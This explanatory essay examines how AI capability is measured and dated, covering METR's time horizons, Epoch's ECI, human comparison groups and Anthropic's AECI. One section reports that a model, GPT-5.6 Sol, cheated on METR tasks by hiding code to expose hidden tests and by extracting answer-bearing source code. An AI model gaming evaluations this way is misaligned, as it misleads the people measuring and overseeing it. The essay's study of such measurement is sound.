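An ECI of 150 puts a model level with GPT-5 but doesn't show what work the model can do. A scale tied to human performance does, because its thresholds can be set at "tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours" or "the scores of PhD-level experts". The drawback is having to measure people, who differ from each other far more than repeated runs of one model do.

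### How a time horizon works

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built the best-known scale of this kind. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software tasks and measured how AI models' success rates fall as tasks take people longer. The first suite had 170 tasks: 66 single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks of between a minute and 30 hours from a collection called HCAST, and seven eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one of the longest is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

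METR hired professionals with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task's length t is usually the geometric mean of their successful times, but researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks. Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

This is the two-parameter curve with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The *time horizon* h is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a fifth of h when β is 0.86. At that β, the model solves 36% of tasks twice as long as h and 12% of tasks ten times as long.

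Each AI model has its own slope β, rather than each test as on the ECI, so two models' curves can cross. A model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. One with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 22.5 minutes. The first model to reach a given task length at 50% may therefore not be the first to reach it at 80%.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so it can fit each AI model separately. Adding a new model doesn't change the old models' scores, and the scale doesn't need a chain of overlapping models. GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes, are on the same scale even though hardly any task could distinguish both from models of similar ability. The scale is only valid if human time tracks difficulty for AI in the same way at every task length.

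It tracks difficulty only loosely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. (The horizon is also not the time a model spends working, since models usually finish several times faster than people.)

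Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the log of the time it takes humans. The relation was close to linear except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR estimates a time horizon of under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so part of the rapid growth between them may come from the time scale itself.

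### The same models on a new suite

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228 tasks. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, which makes the revision a kind of bridge study. The table gives the horizons of seven of these models in minutes.

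| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new suite, the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose. A suite that was simply harder or easier would have changed every horizon by the same factor. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the first suite and 59 times on the new one, an increase of almost two doublings.

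All the new values except GPT-4's fall within the old 95% intervals. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the intervals allow for the variation from using an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks.

For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. At the new rate, the rise in GPT-5's estimate equals about 12 weeks of progress. That rise also makes GPT-5 the first model to pass three hours, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out three and a half months later.

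The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models. If their horizons had fallen as GPT-4's did, the long-run trend would be steeper.

METR ran three models on both task suites in both frameworks, which helps separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the framework. The horizons are again in minutes.

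| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks explain the rise in o3's horizon, since the new software lowered it on the old tasks. Either change alone lowers GPT-4o's horizon to about 6 minutes. On the old tasks, both models scored significantly higher in Vivaria, the old software, while three Claude models showed no significant difference between the two. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because METR had no strict rule for selecting them.

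The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for the best models, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The intervals don't account for error in these times.

### A correction to the curve

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the fit. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

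Such choices affect recent models more because these models solve most of the suite, leaving only a few long tasks to determine where their success rate falls to 50%. If a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks, its horizon is 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the slope. That is 8 hours with a slope of 1 and 11.3 hours with a slope of 0.8. A 20% fall in the horizon is about a third of a doubling, or four to six weeks of progress at METR's recent rates.

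The curve can also give a model a longer 50% horizon for failing very short tasks. It predicts almost no failures on these tasks, so a few failures flatten it and move the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

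METR tried other curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same slope for every model. Curves with the same slope can't cross, so models reach any given task length in the same order at 50% and at 80%.

A few tasks can affect a model's horizon as much as the curve does. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons change by only 5–10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks comes from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 is also good at other problems of that type, so its high scores may be genuine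 but have too much influence on its horizon.

### How long a task takes a person

METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts take a time within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* mentions a task with a listed length in METR's data of 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard version.

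These errors inflate the horizons of the best models rather than cancelling out, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. When METR tried to correct for this, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 25–40%, but METR considers the correction very uncertain.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how uncertainty in human times affects the horizons. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people raises or lowers the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%.

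If all human times are wrong by the same factor, the order of the models and the doubling time stay the same, but the date of a threshold stated in hours changes. A factor of 2.3 would shift that date by 1.2 doublings, or about three and a half to five months. The date for "as good as GPT-5" would not change. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people worked on the harder tasks, which would affect the trend itself.

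The choice of people can matter even more. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times did. A 5- to 18-fold difference is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 10 to 18 months if each doubling takes 131 days, so anyone dating when AI could do "an hour of programming work" has to specify whose hour they mean. METR recommends thinking of a new employee or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project.

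In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample of people is small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic. Both are strong objections to treating the horizon as a measure of how much human work AI can replace. They matter less for comparing AI models, because every model faces the same tasks and the same human times.

METR has since widened its range of tasks, as reported in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models do worse where the work requires judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A time horizon measured on automatically scored programming tasks would overstate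 what models can do on work that requires judgement.

### Three ways to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

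| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or 13 to 20 months of progress at METR's recent rates. None of the three rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could have. Leaving the attempt out assumes the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't solve. Doing so also removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

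METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The task suite could hardly have established this, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable and, according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Sol falls below a 16-hour threshold under the standard rule and above it under the other two.

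### From capability scores to hours

Ho and colleagues used METR's data to give their capability scores a meaning in human time. They took models that had both a capability score C and a time horizon, fitted a straight line from C to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. The result was

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85. The values agree with METR's if the unit is minutes:

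| Model | Release | C | Horizon from the formula | METR, first suite | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2.51 | 108 | 109 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

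The formula gives Claude Opus 4 half the horizon that METR measured on the first suite, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet two-thirds. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, on which Claude models tend to do better than their general scores suggest. An error of one doubling shifts the estimated date by four to five months, so the formula is a poor way to estimate when a particular developer's model reached a given horizon.

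Single benchmarks generally predicted the horizon less well. The median R² was 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough models in common with METR's data, and GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and every benchmark above 0.85 had at most about half as many models as the combined score. SWE-bench Verified's tasks resemble METR's more than most, but its R² was negative, which means it predicted worse than using the average horizon. The comparison is not entirely fair to single benchmarks, because a benchmark whose models span a short period will usually have a lower R².

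Capability scores and horizons both rise over time, and this shared trend alone could produce much of the fit. An R² of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. If capability and log horizon each had a correlation of 0.96 with release date, and were otherwise unrelated, they would have a correlation of 0.92 with each other.

The five models from 2025 in the table allow a rough check. Their order by capability matches their order by first-suite horizon, apart from a tie between o3 and Grok 4, so the two measures agree within a six-month period. Capability has a correlation of 0.90 with log horizon, slightly lower than the 0.94 for release date alone. The line through these five models is less than half as steep as the published one, with one unit of capability multiplying the horizon by about 5, compared with 40 in the formula.

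Five models are too few to show how much of the fit is due to the shared trend, and two of them are the Claude models that the formula misplaces. But they suggest that the formula is better for estimating the typical horizon of leading models in a given period than for converting a gap between two models of the same age.

Extrapolating the formula is also risky. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 is about one capability unit above GPT-5, so the formula would give it a horizon of around 120 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores greatly exceed the length of task that models can handle in real research. The formula may still hold for tasks like METR's, which are less messy than real research, but METR's suite has too few long tasks to confirm this.

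### Groups of people on the capability scale

Another approach is to put people on the scale directly. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected human scores from the papers that introduced the benchmarks and from similar sources, sorted the people into groups, and entered each group into Ho and colleagues' fit as if it were an AI model. The fit then placed each group by its scores:

| Group | Scores used | Capability | When leading models passed it |
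|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | ScienceQA 88%, TriviaQA 80%, MMLU 35% | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | GSM8K 97%, OSWorld 72%, MATH 40%, GPQA Diamond 22% | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain Expert | MMLU 90%, GPQA Diamond 81% and 70% | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | PRBench Finance 80%, FrontierMath 35% | 2.97 | not yet |
| Top Performer | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

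The lab gives the forecast a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028. That looks too narrow, because the threshold depends partly on the scores of individual people. The Top Performer's mathematics score comes from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the geography score comes from a top player of the game GeoBench is based on.

Other entries have equally weak support. The Skilled Generalists' 40% on MATH comes from one computer science student, and the experts' 90% on MMLU is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. The Skilled Generalists' 22% on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing, and because the curve has no floor for guessing, the score counts as evidence of very low ability. The two expert results on GPQA Diamond differ by 0.63 in log-odds, about as much as changing the scaffold can shift a model's result.

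The lab also removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense and visual tests that are easy for people but have been hard for AI models. With all 38, the Average Human ranked above the Domain Expert because the scale rates difficulty by how hard a test is for AI. Researchers had mostly given the common-sense tests to ordinary people and the science tests to experts, so ordinary people got credit for solving problems that are hard for AI. Filling in some of the missing scores with guesses returned most expert groups to the top of the ranking, but the Average Human still ranked too high.

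The lab chose benchmarks on which people and models find similar things difficult, so the sensible order of the groups is not evidence that people and models share a scale. The dates apply to closed technical questions. One reader replied to the post that average people are still employable. The lab also warns that expert-level scores do not mean a model can do an expert's job.

The lab's later version, which covers four abilities, keeps the tests that people find easy and gives separate dates for three abilities. It makes no forecast for the fourth, older question-answering, because recent models' positions on that axis depend on the fit's assumptions rather than on test results. On scientific knowledge, models had passed all nine human groups by August 2026. On agentic work, they were just reaching the Skilled Generalist and were forecast to pass the committee of experts by mid-2027. On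 abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the Average Human and were forecast to reach the Domain Expert in spring 2027.

Those dates come from six of the ten runs of the fit. In the other four, the human groups are on average 2.71 units lower on the agent axis, 0.71 higher on abstract puzzles and 1.58 higher on older question-answering tests. Based on those four runs, leading models would soon pass every human group on the agent axis but would still be below the Average Human on abstract puzzles.

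The scores aren't enough to determine which of the two solutions is right. If a benchmark weights two abilities equally, a group at 2 and 0 has the same expected score as a group at 0 and 2, and only a test that relies on one of the abilities can distinguish them. Few people have taken such tests of agent work, so the fit can place the groups lower on that axis and compensate on others. The two solutions differ by only 0.04 on scientific knowledge, where the data are better. Collecting more human results on agent tasks would help more than rerunning the fit.

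### Costs and task demands

METR has also tried a scale based on money, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which people and an AI model achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where a 1% speed-up costs people roughly $2,500, based on 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure needs no pass mark, but a model can cross a dollar threshold because its provider cut prices, so the measure is better suited to dating when AI became worth buying than when it became capable.

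The difficulty of a task can also come from its content. ADeLe, the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, uses 18 written rubrics to rate how much a question demands of abilities such as reasoning or subject knowledge. A model's ability on each scale then follows from the level of demand at which it starts to fail. The four kinds of scale rest on different assumptions:

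| Scale | What sets a task's difficulty | What must hold for dates to be right |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | AI models' scores | A benchmark is equally hard for equally able models of every generation. |
| Time horizon | The time people take | Human time tracks difficulty for AI in the same way at every length and for every generation. |
| Human groups on a capability scale | AI models' scores | People and AI models find the same tasks hard. |
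| Demand ratings | A rubric applied to the task | The rubric covers what makes tasks hard for AI, and raters apply it consistently. |

Demand ratings need no human test-takers, and an analyst can rate a new task before any model has tried it. But the levels of a rubric have no natural unit, so each step up need not add the same difficulty for AI. If a language model does the rating, replacing it with a newer one could also change the scale, just as rewording a prompt can change the verdicts of a model used as a judge.

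Scales based on human times or demand ratings can still drift when developers train models on a type of task. A task that takes people two hours is still rated at two hours after a developer has trained a model on hundreds like it. If such training made every task 0.8 easier in log-odds for newer models, their horizons would grow by a factor of 2.5 at a slope of 0.86, equivalent to four to six months of progress. An analyst could look for this by timing people on new kinds of task, or rating the tasks' demands, and comparing the gap between old and new models on those tasks with the gap on familiar ones.

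## Reading a date off a scale, and how wrong it can be

To date a threshold crossing, an analyst chooses a level on the scale and lists the leading models by release date. The crossing lies between the release dates of the last record-setting model below that level and the first model above it. Score error widens this range, and dividing the error in points by the frontier's growth in points per year gives the error in years.

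Epoch AI publishes the figures this requires. In its data of 1 September 2026, these models held the record around an ECI of 155:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 151.28 to 155.05 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 153.04 to 157.24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 153.70 to 159.65 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 156.10 to 161.24 |

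The crossing falls between 18 November and 11 December 2025, or on 11 December if only released models count. But GPT-5.2 Pro cleared 155 by just 0.07 points. Gemini 3 Pro's interval reaches 155, and GPT-5.4 Pro is the first model whose whole interval lies above it, so the date could be anywhere from 18 November 2025 to 5 March 2026, a range of 15 weeks. Dividing the width of GPT-5.2 Pro's interval, 4.2 points, by 14 points a year gives nearly the same range, about 16 weeks.

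An analyst with access to the Bayesian draws can do better by noting which release first exceeds 155 in each draw. The probability that a given release was the first is the share of draws in which it comes first. This method also accounts for errors that several models share.

Dating a crossing by the first score above a level tends to give a date that is too early, because that model may have scored above the level by luck. Suppose five models each have a true capability one point below the level, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The chance that at least one of them scores above the level is 71%. This effect grows with the number of models in the table.

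Converting a range of scores into a range of dates also requires choosing a growth rate. The 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0. That is a little over four months of progress at 14 points a year, but ten months at 6 points a year, the pace before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Either rate could apply to o1-mini because, as the first reasoning model, it belongs to both periods.

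Using the list of releases avoids the choice. After a large jump in the frontier, the error in the resulting date is mostly in one direction. For example, the first model above 135 is o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024. No earlier model's interval extends past 131, and the interval for o1, released that December, starts at about 141. So the September date could be up to 14 weeks too early but is very unlikely to be too late.

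None of this accounts for models missing from Epoch's table. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff had an early version for internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the card came out on 7 April. Anthropic then gave the model only to selected partners. The model has no entry in the table, so a reader would attribute any level it reached first to a later model.

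### An 8-hour horizon, dated four ways

Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability to a time horizon makes it possible to test the procedure. An 8-hour horizon is 480 minutes, and solving the formula for capability gives

C = (ln 480 + 4.58) / 3.69 = 2.91.

GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, has a capability of 2.65. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would reach 2.91 after another 0.48 years, on about 29 January 2026.

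The same capability level, 2.91, corresponds to 156.3 on the ECI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch's table gives two more dates, one from its trend line and one from model releases. METR's measured horizons give a fourth date.

| Method | Date of an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| From GPT-5 at 0.55 units a year | 29 January 2026 |
| Trend line on the ECI reaches 156.3 | mid-January 2026 |
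| First release above 156.3 on the ECI | between 5 February and 5 March 2026 |
| METR's horizons pass 8 hours | between 24 November 2025 and 5 February 2026 |

The first three all use the formula, so only METR's measurements are an independent check. They put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the projected date falls a week before Opus 4.6 came out. The Opus 4.5 value predates METR's correction of March 2026 and the Opus 4.6 value doesn't, but correcting the Opus 4.5 value would only move it further below 8 hours.

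The upper end of METR's range is less certain. Excluding the tasks that METR has published lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make a later model the first to cross the threshold.

The close agreement is partly luck. The 95% interval for the growth rate, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, alone spreads the projected date from 29 December to 9 March. The formula can also get a single model's horizon wrong by a factor of two, as it did for Claude Opus 4. An error of that size equals 0.19 units of capability, which shifts the date by another four months in either direction.

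### When the scale or the setup changes

The capability scores that Ho and colleagues published can be converted to ECI points by fixing the same two models that Epoch uses. The converted scores show how far other models moved between the paper's 2025 fit and the September 2026 edition.

| Model | 2025 fit, in ECI points | September 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 | +1.2 |
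| Claude 3 Opus | 126.7 | 126.5 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 | +1.0 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.8 | 141.8 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 | +2.3 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 | +1.5 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 | +0.4 |

The largest shift, for Claude Opus 4, equals two months of progress at 14 points a year. Crossing dates can move further than that, because they jump from one release to another. In the 2025 fit, o1-mini passes a level of 138 on 12 September 2024. In the newer edition it falls short, so the date moves three months later, to o1's release on 17 December 2024. The same revision moves the date for a level of 142 more than two months earlier. In the newer edition o1 passes that level, but in the 2025 fit it falls short, as do o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out within the following ten weeks.

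New benchmark results are only one cause of these shifts. Epoch also switched to the Bayesian method, and the paper lists particular reasoning settings, whereas the index gives one value per model.

All the models in the table score close to the two fixed points or between them. The scores of older and weaker models can change more between editions of Epoch's table. Llama 2-70B scores 113.6 in this edition and about 117 in another, a difference equal to about half a year of progress at the slower pace of that period.

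A date can also change because someone finds a better way to run an old model. The Mythos Preview card includes a task of speeding up a piece of code, and equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work. With the standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold, less than Opus 4.5's 252-fold. With an experimental scaffold it reached 427-fold, more than Mythos Preview's 399-fold. The first model over the 40-hour mark is therefore either Opus 4.6, from 5 February 2026, or Mythos Preview, from two months later, depending on whether the experimental scaffold counts.

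Anthropic also had to rerun Opus 4.6 on these tasks after finding a bug that had limited the model to a fifth of the text it can handle at once.

If the analyst always uses a model's best score so far, new runs can only move a threshold's crossing date earlier. Old models that nobody retests keep their original dates. It therefore helps to give, with each crossing date, the model's release date and the cut-off date for the scaffolds and prompts the analyst counted. A regulator asking what people could do with a model at the time needs an early cut-off. A forecaster asking what the model could do in principle will find the best later result more useful, as long as older models got similar attention.

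### Dating a change of pace

Finding the date when progress sped up is harder than dating a level, because the analyst has to estimate two growth rates and the date when one changed to the other. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models and estimated from the data that the bend came in April 2024. The frontier gained 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. They had decided to count only a ratio above 2 as a speed-up, so this result fell just short.

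Ho and colleagues also ran the method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months when the doubling affected all models. But when they simulated steady progress, it reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method caught every real speed-up, a reported one would multiply the odds that progress had sped up by only 2.6, raising a 50% probability to 72%. They recommend treating a reported speed-up as a reason to investigate.

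Epoch AI later took a different approach. It sorted models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups, then drew a line for each group through the models that had set a group record on release. The line through the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises 6 points a year. The line through the 13 reasoning models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024, rises 14 points a year. Epoch chose September 2024 because the first reasoning models came out that month; it did not estimate the date.

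The two analyses may describe the same event. On 12 September 2024, Epoch's non-reasoning line stands at 132.6 and its reasoning line at 137.3. The frontier therefore jumped by almost five points, nearly nine months of progress at the old pace, and also began to rise faster. A fitted line whose two pieces must meet, as they do in Ho and colleagues' simulated trends, cannot jump, so the steeper piece has to start early to make up the height. Epoch's reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was available. The fit could therefore show a bend in April 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

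The size of the speed-up depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. A straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 rises by 8.6 points a year if GPT-4 is at the bottom of that interval and by 3.9 if it is at the top. The later pace of 14 points a year is 1.6 times the first figure and 3.6 times the second. Most values in that range imply a substantial speed-up, but its size is uncertain.

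### Are the distances real?

All these growth rates depend on a point representing the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Only the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve guarantees this, and there is no obvious reason why tests of chess puzzles, science questions and software repair should all follow one. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

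Rescaling the ECI while keeping the models in the same order shows which results depend on the assumption. One such rescaling is log(ECI − 116), which is defined only for scores above 116, but every frontier model since GPT-4 scores above that. The table compares this scale with the original ECI, using GPT-4, o1-mini and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) to calculate growth.

| | ECI | ln(ECI − 116) |
|---|---|---|
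| First release above an ECI of 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 |
| Growth a year, GPT-4 to o1-mini | 7.0 | 0.47 |
| Growth a year, o1-mini to Fable 5 | 14.9 | 0.47 |
| o1-mini's 90% interval at the later growth rate | 4 months | 7 months |
| Level of 140, interpolated between o1-mini and o1 | 4 November 2024 | 7 November 2024 |
| Level of 180, extrapolated from Fable 5 | August 2027 | February 2027 |

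Changing the scale leaves the crossing date the same, as it must, but removes the speed-up. Dates interpolated between two neighbouring releases differ by only three days, because the two scales are nearly proportional over such a short stretch. The extrapolated dates differ by six months.

Epoch AI accepts that the trend's absolute slope is meaningless, but holds that relative changes in slope show whether progress has sped up or slowed down. That is true if the ECI's units are constant, which is disputed.

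A better argument for the ECI is that its logistic scale is simpler. One more point on the ECI changes a model's log-odds on a given benchmark by the same amount wherever the model starts. On the logarithmic scale, the shape of the benchmarks' curves would have to change with difficulty in a specific way. This is a reason to prefer the ECI as a convention, but not evidence that it is the correct scale, since a clipped straight line fits the data equally well.

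A single new score would also be unlikely to show whether the trend is straight on the ECI or on the logarithmic scale. Extended from Fable 5, a straight line on the ECI reaches about 166 in early September 2026, and a straight line on the logarithmic scale reaches about 168. That gap of about 2 points is small compared with Fable 5's own 90% interval, which is 6.4 points wide.

The strongest reply is that a measure with different units also shows a speed-up. Ho and colleagues note that the doubling time of METR's horizons may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75. These horizons are measured in hours of human work, which have a meaning outside the statistical model, and METR's tasks are different from Epoch's benchmarks.

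The two measures could still share a flaw. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 test multi-step reasoning, which the new models were built for. METR's suite changes in a similar way, from single actions in the shortest tasks to long chains of work in the longest. If both scales stretch at the point where models move on to the newer kind of test, both will show a speed-up there. Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI supports this possibility, since models crossed that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

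An analyst can avoid the problem by reporting the time between two named levels. For example, GPT-5 came out almost 29 months after GPT-4, whatever the scale. But judging whether the next 29 months bring more or less progress means comparing distances on a scale, which requires choosing a unit.

### Anthropic's index and its research threshold

Anthropic uses a version of the ECI to help judge whether AI has crossed a threshold defined as a rate of progress. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the threshold is AI speeding up research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged earlier models partly by whether they failed a set of research tasks. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the top human thresholds on all of them, so the tasks could no longer show that a model was below the policy's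 threshold.

Anthropic introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI) in the Mythos Preview card of April 2026. It is fitted to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. It is intended to rule out AI having sped up general progress, which it can do only if progress has not sped up. If progress has sped up, Anthropic must find out why.

Few models and evaluations appear in both the internal and the public data, so an error in one shared result could shift all of one developer's models relative to the rest, as in the chain of three models. For this reason, Anthropic says that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones. Such an error would matter less for a trend through Anthropic's own models, as long as the internal benchmarks connect those models well. But most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so its position is uncertain.

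To look for a speed-up, Anthropic fitted two lines to its record-setting models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on this result, gives the slopes behind these figures, which rise from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a break at Opus 4.5 and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break at Opus 4.6.

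The higher ratio is based on only two models, released two months apart. A slope of 67.4 points a year over that time is a rise of about 11 points, or more than eight months of progress at the earlier pace. Ratios from such short periods depend as much on release schedules as on research. If Mythos Preview had come out two months later with the same score, the slope would have been half as steep.

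Anthropic checked its result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reports that the ratio stayed relatively stable. It also refitted the scale at each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The company says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. That concern is justified, because outside estimates reported in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Mythos Preview on trend on the public index.

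The card concludes that Anthropic's progress did bend upwards but that AI did not double its pace, for four reasons:

- The people involved said in interviews that the gains came from human research, without significant help from AI.
- The slope reflects work done with earlier models. Any help from Mythos Preview itself would appear only in its successors.
- Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, on a geometric average, but Anthropic estimates that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power.
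- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

The interviews are the most direct evidence but, as Anthropic admits, also the hardest for outsiders to check. The second reason is sound, but it raises a problem for the method. If a model's help shows up in the index only through later models, the index will date the threshold crossing at least one generation late.

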